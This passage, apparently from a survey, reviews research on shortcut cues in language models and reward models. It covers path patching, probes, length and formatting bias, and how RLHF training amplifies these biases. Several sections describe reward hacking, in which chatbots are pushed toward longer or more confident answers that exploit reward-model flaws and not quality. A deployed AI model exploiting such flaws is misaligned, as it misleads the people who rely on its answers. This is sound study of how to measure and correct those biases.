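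Removing one cue may also make a model rely more on another. Zhao and colleagues base this warning on image classifiers, which relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. Classifiers trained with both cues performed between those trained with each alone, so removing the weaker cue could leave a model more dependent on the stronger one. Their method, MiMu, penalises confident mistakes and hides random parts of the input from the model's attention during training. It raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7% with little change on ordinary items. But the text experiments tested only for reliance on shared words, so they don't show that MiMu can handle several kinds of cue in text.

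Zhou and colleagues tested three existing methods for resisting shortcuts against their planted cues, and none resisted every cue. One method, A2R, bases its prediction only on the sentences that seem relevant. On Yelp, its F1 barely changed when the researchers reversed the country and city cue (0.505 to 0.501). But leaving out sentences can't remove a style that every sentence shares, and when they reversed formal and casual language, A2R's F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.191, a bigger drop than BERT's (0.612 to 0.397).

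Paraphrasing the training data does not reliably remove cues either. Mateos Salles had language models paraphrase texts that contained planted tokens, and enough of the tokens survived to control the predictions of a model fine-tuned on the paraphrases.

### Planted cues and natural ones

Planted cues are often more predictive of the label and easier to detect than natural ones. Mateos Salles measured how much each common token reveals about the label in real datasets, such as film reviews, and found that most reveal very little, so a token that nearly determines the label, like the planted date, is rare. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier studies for inserting letters or words that are unrealistically easy to detect, although some of the same criticism applies to the word "honestly".

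Compared with planted cues, natural cues are more often numerous, weak and hard to separate from the signal. Researchers can delete a planted "honestly" from a restaurant review without changing the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant, but deleting "not" from a hypothesis changes its meaning.

The Bible experiment uses a more natural cue, but it requires the same passage in several translations. In most collections, each text exists in only one style. The text then determines the style, so α would be 0 even if every style covered the same topics equally often.

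## Evidence from inside the model

Most of the checks so far infer what a model uses from its answers. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look for where it processes a cue, block that processing, and see whether the answers change. If they change mainly on texts that contain the cue, that is good evidence that the model relies on the cue. This test doesn't require retraining the model or removing the cue from the text.

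A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each vector separately. The model computes its answer from the last token's final vector.

### Tracing an actor's name

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and traced their effect through GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained it to classify excerpts from about 25,000 reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the excerpts, they inserted either a "Good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "Bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, changing only the name:

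| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the researchers planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

To find the components responsible, they used a method called path patching:

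1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the Bad actor.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.

If the replacement moves the answer towards "positive", that component was carrying some of the name's effect. Across 200 reviews, one attention head had by far the largest direct effect on the answer, and two others had smaller effects. The main head attended more to the planted name than to random names. A second round of patching showed that these heads got their information mostly from the MLPs, especially the first MLP.

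The MLPs therefore seem to add features of the actor to the name's vector, and the heads turn those features into a push towards a label. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so neither the name's vector nor the push it produces can reflect the words that come later in the review.

In one of two tests of this explanation, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the model positive reviews with a random name but inserted the activations that the Bad actor's name had produced along this route. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, a little over half of the drop that the Bad actor's name itself caused, so some of the name's influence must take other routes.

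They also disabled the heads, after which a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. Most of the remaining loss came from the Good actor, whose name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Disabling the heads may have worked better for the Bad actor because the researchers had used that name to trace the route.

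*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Qwen, which became less confident when a physics problem contained a distracting cue. Disabling four attention heads in one layer reversed this drop, and one head accounted for nearly all of the effect. Twenty random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect on average. But disabling the four heads also left the model more confident with the cue than without it. Disabling part of a model can therefore show that the part matters without restoring the answer the model would have given if the cue had been absent.

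### Finding cues to test

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which cue to trace because they had planted it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for unknown cues. Their method tests a model from the outside, but it can identify cues that are worth tracing inside. It has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.
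2. A program removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
3. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 training examples. It keeps those that are significantly linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
4. It checks whether the target model predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
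5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label.
6. The program compares the target model's probabilities before and after the edit. The model counts as using the pattern if the probability of the linked label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

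For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the second step. The statistical step selected ten, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label was a word like "always" in the premise together with one like "never" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but neither model met the test's criterion for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the test had only 27 edited pairs and the average fall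 of 7.4 points was about as large as for some of the patterns that met the criterion.

They also ran the method on two sets of film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". BERT used none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. However, the edits had to keep each review's sentiment, so a negative review remained negative after losing "terrible". BERT may still use such words when the rest of the text is less clear.

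In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect of any pattern. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so they are hardly an incidental cue. The method can show that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the model should use it, as Eisenstein argued about informative words.

A human reviewer found that the label was still correct for 94 of 100 edited texts. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate what each pattern does alone. The method also misses topics and styles that a line of code can't detect.

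Ravuru and Srivastava reduced the models' reliance on these patterns by using them in a version of product-of-experts training. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa.

They also applied the first three steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a preferred ("chosen") response and a rejected one. They didn't tell GPT-4o which biases to look for. These are some of the patterns it found:

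| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the response | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

A reward model could therefore score above chance on parts of this benchmark by judging length or formatting. The researchers did not test any reward models, so the table shows only that the cues are available. Some cues may be partly legitimate, since an apology often accompanies a refusal, which can be the right response to a dangerous request.

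### Why reading a property does not prove use

Probes are a common way to look for a cue inside a model, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, BERT's activations contained information about who did what to whom, but its answers depended on word overlap. A probe can also score well by relying on incidental cues in its own training texts, as when a probe for lies learns to recognise the topics of those texts instead.

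*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows how to check for these problems. Its controls also apply to shortcuts, although the study isn't about one. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 mildly awkward writing requests and responded to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict which requests would get a question, using the model's activations just before it began to respond.

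Each activation vector had 8,192 numbers, so a probe could fit 100 training examples perfectly even if the labels were random. Jalal-Kamali therefore tested the probe only on examples it wasn't trained on, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. The probe trained on the true labels reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.50, and scored higher than all 200 probes trained on shuffled labels.

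Shuffling the labels rules out luck, but the probe may still be relying on features of the prompt rather than the model's decision. To check this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had not written any of the responses. This probe scored 0.72 at predicting what the large model would do, probably because ambiguous requests are more likely to get a question. About 60% of the original probe's score above chance could therefore be obtained from another model's representations of the prompts. Even the 0.15 gap between the two probes may not reflect the large model's decision, since a larger model may represent the same prompt in more detail.

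Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Activations that differ between two kinds of text define a direction, and researchers can remove that direction from an activation:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation vector and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Jalal-Kamali calculated a direction from half of the requests and removed it while the model responded to the other half, then swapped the halves. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying questions in the same two halves. The random direction still changed the wording of most responses, so it was a meaningful control.

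Kumar and Chopra (2026) show the contrast between reading and use more clearly in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. For five of the models, they also calculated a direction separating prompts with a source's endorsement from prompts without one. In four of these, adding the direction to prompts with no note switched 16% to 59% of correct answers to the wrong one, while a direction calculated from shuffled labels had no effect.

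In the fifth model, Gemma-4, the direction revealed whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but removing it only lowered agreement with the wrong source from 58.7% to 55.8%. Gemma-4 clearly responded to the endorsement, so it must have used the information in some other form. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) advises caution about null results in general because a model may carry the cue along a different direction or encode it in a way that no single direction captures.

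The same paper warns against choosing where to intervene by looking for the largest effect, because this biases later tests of whether the effect is specific. Such a search can also mislead when results vary between runs. At the strongest setting Kumar and Chopra tried on Gemma-4, adding the direction changed 10.6% of the model's correct answers, but a rerun of the same setting changed only 1.7%. Choosing the setting on one set of texts and measuring the effect on another would reduce this problem.

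### Overlap between cue and task

A probe's direction might still help to predict whether a cue will do harm. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes comparing two probes, one trained to read the task's label and the other to read the cue:

overlap = |cos(task direction, cue direction)|

The overlap is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data in which 99% of the examples followed a shortcut. In one task, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third task was natural language inference with word overlap as the cue.

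Singh then repeated the training with a penalty for overlap between the two directions. The table shows accuracy without and with the penalty on test data where the cue no longer helps.

| Cue | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6% → 79.6% | 61.2% → 71.2% |
| Word overlap | 80.2% → 90.2% | 81.3% → 91.3% |
| Speaker label | 86.0% → 85.8% | 88.2% → 88.0% |

The penalty didn't help with the speaker label, even though probes could detect that cue almost perfectly. The cue's direction was already nearly perpendicular to the task's (overlap below 0.01), so the penalty had almost nothing to remove. Singh concludes that a cue is harmful when its direction aligns with the task's, and that being detectable by a probe doesn't by itself make it harmful.

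The results suggest that a cue can do harm even when its overlap is low. Without the penalty, Llama did 14 points worse when the speaker label was missing than when it was present, close to the 15-point gap for word overlap. In a separate experiment with less training data, the speaker label's gap was 30 points. A model can add up evidence from perpendicular directions, so a cue with no overlap can still dominate its answer. Another method, which gives extra weight to examples the model first got wrong, narrowed the speaker label's gap on Llama to 12 points.

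All four improvements in the table are also exactly 10.0 points, a surprising coincidence across two models and two tasks, so the result needs replication.

Two cues can have very similar directions inside a model and still have different effects, so measuring the angle between the directions is no substitute for intervening on them. Kumar and Chopra compared wrong answers endorsed by a source with wrong answers endorsed by the user. The directions for the two endorsements had a cosine of 0.90 to 0.99. Yet in GPT-OSS, removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 78 points and slightly raised agreement with the user, while removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 16 points and with the source by 9.

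### Correcting answers without locating the cue

Internal evidence can also help correct a model when nobody knows which cue is misleading it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed that patients had each of 16 diseases. When they changed one gender word and kept the clinical evidence the same, the share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

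Their method converts the activations at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no", as if that layer were the last. It then compares an early layer with the final one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method pushes the model further towards that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has grown little, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

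This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall. It fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension but rose by more than 3 percentage points for two of the diseases.

The corrections favoured errors linked to gender. The method fixed 19.8% of errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, compared with 4.9% of those that remained. The first kind might be easier to fix, so Sakib and colleagues also pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount. That fixed about 14% of each kind, so ease of correction doesn't explain the difference.

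The method also helped with the drug-use task, where mentions of alcohol and smoking can mislead models. Deleting those mentions changed 31.7% of the answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. These experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method doesn't identify the cue behind any particular error.

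## Reward models: length and formatting in place of quality

Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search found length and formatting cues in a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer people preferred, and train a language model to give that answer the higher score. The difference between two scores translates into a probability:

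P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. When one answer scores a point higher, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%. The scores are meant to depend on the quality of the answer, not on incidental cues such as length, formatting and flattery.

Suppose a correct answer of 100 words deserves a score of 2.0 and a wrong answer of 300 words deserves 1.7. The correct answer then has a 57% chance of being preferred. If the reward model has also learned to add 0.2 points per 100 words, the correct answer scores 2.2 and the wrong answer scores 2.3.

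*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The reward model FsfairX gave −3.047 to a short, correct answer and −3.031 to a longer one that used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone". The formula that converts score differences into preference probabilities gives the wrong answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred. But a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer would keep the wrong one every time.

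### Skew in the data and in the models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such cues in 2,500 answer pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could learn to favor lists and jargon from these data, but the figures don't show that people liked the lists or jargon themselves. Experts, for example, may use more jargon and also give better answers.

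To separate the cues from quality, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. To control for the effects of rewriting, they then had it remove the added feature and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, they tested 100 pairs on three chatbots acting as judges and four reward models trained on the Skywork data. Three people also judged each pair.

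The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists about as much, and the models disagreed with them on only about 13% of those pairs, so the preference for lists was mostly not an error. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. The average disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%. Even a perfect reward model would disagree sometimes, because the majority vote of three people is noisy.

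On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The models therefore rewarded features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

### Benchmarks that control for style

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick a correct answer over a wrong one when their styles differ. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark's creators took detailed answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) and had a language model rewrite each in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. They then paired every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the wrong answer does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

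Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, report results for six reward models, including these three:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 92% | 74% | 34% |
| Skywork | 89% | 75% | 47% |
| URM | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| Average of all six | 88% | 74% | 46% |

The Normal column measures how well the models judge answers when style can't help. The 42-point gap between Easy and Hard shows how strongly they rely on style, though part of it could come from missing information, since a short version may leave out reasoning that would help a reward model recognise a right answer. Tulu's 34% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so Tulu usually followed style when style and correctness conflicted.

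Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a similar test from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. They selected pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models scored the preferred answer higher in only 20% to 51% of pairs. This test is harsher than RM-Bench because its pairs were selected by how people voted. Some votes are careless, and if a careless voter chose the shorter answer when the longer one was better, a reward model that scored the pair correctly would be marked wrong.

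### When length carries information

A longer answer may explain more, and readers may want the explanation, so removing every effect of length could make a reward model worse. To tell whether a model rewards length itself or the added content, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied length while holding correctness fixed. They had a language model try grade-school maths problems many times, and kept one right and one wrong solution to each. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had the model expand the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model may tend to score long answers higher or lower in general, but it should pick the right solution over the wrong one equally often whether the right one is the original or the expanded version.

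None of the five reward models chose the right solution reliably regardless of its length. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, often chose the right solution when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

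A simple correlation would not have shown this. On a general benchmark, one of these newer models' scores correlated with length at +0.27, perhaps because the longer answers there were better.

Fein and colleagues tested other cues in the same way:

- Hedging: when they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the confident one.
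- Agreement: they used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time.
- Familiar style: scores were weakly correlated with how typical an answer's wording was of particular language models, which suggests that reward models respond to the fingerprints described earlier.

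They then removed the direction for each cue from the reward models' activations, as Jalal-Kamali did for clarifying questions. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The method did not work for agreement, because the models then also agreed less with users who were right.

Shinoda and colleagues found on RM-Bench that adjusting reward models for length can overcorrect. They applied two existing corrections to the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score per character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimated effect.

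| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 76% | 50% | 71% |
| Fixed penalty | 82% | 77% | 60% | 73% |
| Estimated length effect | 60% | 74% | 80% | 71% |

The second correction reversed the bias. FsfairX now scored 20 points higher when the right answer had the plainer style, but its average hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the average would think the correction had done nothing.

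### How training amplifies a small bias

A biased classifier makes mistakes on the texts people give it. A biased reward model also changes which texts people get, because developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. In theory, training ends with:

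new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give a long or a short answer, both are equally good, and the reward model scores the long one 0.2 higher. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the long answer 55% of the time instead of 50%, which is a slight error. But if β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by e², or about 7.4, so the chatbot gives it 88% of the time. If β is 0.02, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the chatbot almost never gives the short answer. Real training may stop well before this point, but it still shifts the chatbot toward long answers.

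Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that a reward model's own accuracy can be misleading. They trained the same maths model with different reward models and checked its final answers. Before this training, the maths model got 66.9% right.

| Reward model | Its accuracy on answer pairs | Maths model's accuracy after training |
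|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM (the researchers' own) | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM is a reward model designed to filter out information irrelevant to people's preferences. It was less than two points behind the standard reward model on answer pairs, but the maths model trained with it finished about 20 points behind the one trained with the standard model. During training, InfoRM's scores and the share of correct answers diverged sharply. Yang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length contributed to the failure, since the reward models they compared with CausalRM gave longer solutions lower scores, but they did not isolate that cause.

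### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

If a chatbot can no longer gain by writing more, it may gain in some other way that has nothing to do with quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with a strong reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

adjusted score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

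They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, starting from different random seeds. As the penalty increased, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

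The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and got fewer open-ended TriviaQA questions right. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

It is less clear how the length penalty had these effects. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that once length was penalised, optimising for reward raised confidence instead, which reward models are known to favour. But hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty would discourage it even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. The 15-point loss of accuracy also seems large next to a 0.04 rise in confidence, and may have come partly from answers that left out useful reasoning. Repeating the experiment with a reward model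 that doesn't favour confidence would help separate these explanations. Sycophancy, another bias the model could have exploited, didn't change significantly.

The researchers also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality. In their proof, a reward model adds up three features of an answer, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length from the sum. Compared with training on the original scores, training on the corrected ones then has these effects:

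change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

The covariances are those in the chatbot's answers before training. The correction makes the chatbot more confident if its longer answers tend to be more hesitant, and worse if they tend to be better. The second case is the mathematical form of the objection about useful length. A benchmark made from other chatbots' answers doesn't measure these covariances, so a correction with a given benchmark score can help one chatbot and harm another.

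The way to test a corrected reward model is to train a chatbot with it, or at least use it to pick the best of many answers, and then measure the quality of the answers along with several biases. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias and found none that reported all of this. Twelve showed that the answers improved but didn't report what happened to the other biases.

They also retested the correction that had reversed FsfairX's bias. Across all the answers to a set of general prompts, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. For three of the four, this correlation was stronger than the original one.

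### Methods that target several biases at once

Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid this problem by correcting many biases together. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, edits only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies the activations by a set of weights to get a score. It first learns a direction for each of several cues, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it finds the cues that most affect the scores and reduces the weights along their directions. It doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

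The average accuracy of five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench and from about 33% to 51% on the test made from Arena votes. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to train two chatbots from different families. The edit reduced needless length and sycophancy and kept quality about the same, according to Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of the answers. This is much closer to the evidence Lamparth and colleagues ask for than a benchmark score alone, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not rate confidence, the trait that rose in their experiment.

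Shinoda and colleagues' method finds the neurons most strongly correlated with five features of style, including length and bold text, and fixes their activations at typical values. It largely avoids the losses on Easy pairs that other corrections cause, but it also removes little of the bias. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 1.9 points for one reward model and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. SteerRM, which switches off internal features that respond to Markdown, raised accuracy on Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.1. A gap of about 30 points remained between accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs.

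CausalRM divides a reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. An adversary, like the one Kumar and colleagues used to demote topic, discourages the other part from holding information about people's preferences. To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. They tested the reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. Yang and colleagues treat this as a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is much easier to isolate than agreement with a user's mistaken opinion.

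In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward relevance to the prompt instead of penalising specific cues. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer, using four different answers to each prompt so that it learns what the answers share. A low reconstruction error suggests that the answer addresses the prompt. The decoder scored the original answer above a version with added stylistic features 87.7% of the time, but was near chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Relevance therefore does not measure quality, and the researchers use it only to adjust the training of an ordinary reward model. They also had to switch off this adjustment for some pairs, because a proper refusal of a dangerous request can look off-topic.

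These methods may still shift the optimization pressure to a cue that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues argue that even a good test of several biases can only show that the pressure hasn't moved to another bias it covers.

### AI judges and public rankings

Researchers also use chatbots to judge other chatbots, so the same cues affect rankings. In the experiment with edited answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed considerably from people's. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

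AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, reports both an ordinary win rate and one adjusted for length. Shinoda and colleagues trained two chatbots with each of two reward models, with and without the fixed length penalty. In all four cases, the penalty raised the adjusted win rate and lowered the ordinary one. For Llama 3 8B with one of the reward models, the adjusted rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5% while the ordinary rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether the penalty improved the chatbots depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers was justified, which neither win rate measures.

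Rankings based on people's votes raise the same question. Chatbot Arena's operators published a way to control for style in 2024. It adds a term to the formula that turns votes into rankings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style effect × difference in style))

The style effect is estimated from the votes, along with each chatbot's strength. A chatbot that wins mainly by writing longer, more heavily formatted answers then drops in the ranking. But if longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, the estimated style effect includes that benefit, and a chatbot that explains things well loses credit for it. Fein and colleagues could avoid this problem in maths by checking which answers were right, but most questions people ask on the site have no answer key.

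## Case study: predicting which research idea will work

Testing a research idea in AI can take weeks, so a model that could pick the better of two ideas in advance would save a lot of work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a system to do this. It takes summaries of two ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and the benchmarks researchers used to compare them. It then predicts which idea won on more of the benchmarks, and is meant to base that prediction on the substance of the ideas.

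Wen and colleagues took ideas and results from conference papers and told a language model to summarize the ideas without including any results. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's results, because different papers may use different settings. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea came out after the model's knowledge cutoff of June 1, 2024.

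The fine-tuned system picked the winner in 77% of the pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the same search tool. A model got a pair right only if it picked the winner twice, once with the ideas in each order. Under this rule, tossing a coin each time would score 25%, while choosing one idea at random and sticking with it in both orders would score 50%.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs about language technology to 25 experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs and the system for 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. On average, the experts sided with their panel's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Unlike the experts, the system had seen 6,000 pairs built in the same way. It could have learned from them how to judge ideas, or just a quirk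 of the dataset.

### Other ways to pick the winner

At least five incidental cues might predict the winner:

- Recency: newer methods tend to beat older ones.
- Length: a longer summary may describe a more developed method.
- Complexity: methods with more mathematics or more parts may do better on benchmarks.
- Famous laboratories: well-funded groups may publish stronger methods.
- Signs of the source paper's own idea: researchers seldom publish a method that loses to its competitors.

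The last cue could be very informative in published papers, but it is useless to someone choosing between two untested ideas. Papers often describe competing methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, which would reveal which idea is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues therefore based the summary of each competing method on the paper that introduced it. Other signs may remain, such as a summary that presents an idea as the solution to earlier methods' weaknesses.

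Wen and colleagues argue that the dataset has no trivial shortcuts, because fine-tuning an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This is some evidence against very simple cues such as length. But GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge ends in September 2021, so it would struggle to tell which of two recent methods is newer or which laboratory produced each one.

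### Three checks designed by hand

To check for reliance on recency, Wen and colleagues split the test pairs into those where the newer idea won, those where it lost, and those where the two ideas came out within three months of each other. Accuracy was similar across the groups. A system that always picked the newer idea would have got every pair wrong in the group where the newer idea lost.

Accuracy on the pairs in which the newer idea lost also partly tests whether the model favors the source paper's own idea, which is usually newer than its competitors. But some of those pairs may compare two competitors. Accuracy on the pairs in which the paper's own idea lost would be a more direct test.

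A similar split by length showed that the system slightly favoured the longer idea, though it could still often recognise a long idea that had failed.

For the third check, the researchers added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the summaries of the losing ideas. Accuracy held up, so the system does not simply favour ideas with a famous name. It could still favour famous laboratories by recognising their work, since models can often infer who wrote a paper from its content.

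### Cues proposed by a language model

To look for cues they had not thought of, Wen and colleagues used a language model:

1. Show it five pairs, with the ideas sorted into those the system preferred and those it did not, and ask how the two groups differ. Do this 500 times.
2. For each proposed cue, ask whether the winning idea in each test pair has more of it than the losing idea.
3. Discard the cue if the answer is yes for fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the pairs. This left 289 cues.
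4. Compare the system's accuracy on the "yes" pairs, where the cue helps, with its accuracy on the rest.

| Cue | Accuracy where it helps | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| New conceptual frameworks for learning representations | 81.6% | 61.2% |
| Focus on a specific domain or task | 80.6% | 62.0% |
| More technical detail in the description | 77.9% | 70.6% |
| Advanced probability and mathematics | 79.7% | 73.8% |
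| Average of all 289 cues | 81.3% | 68.5% |

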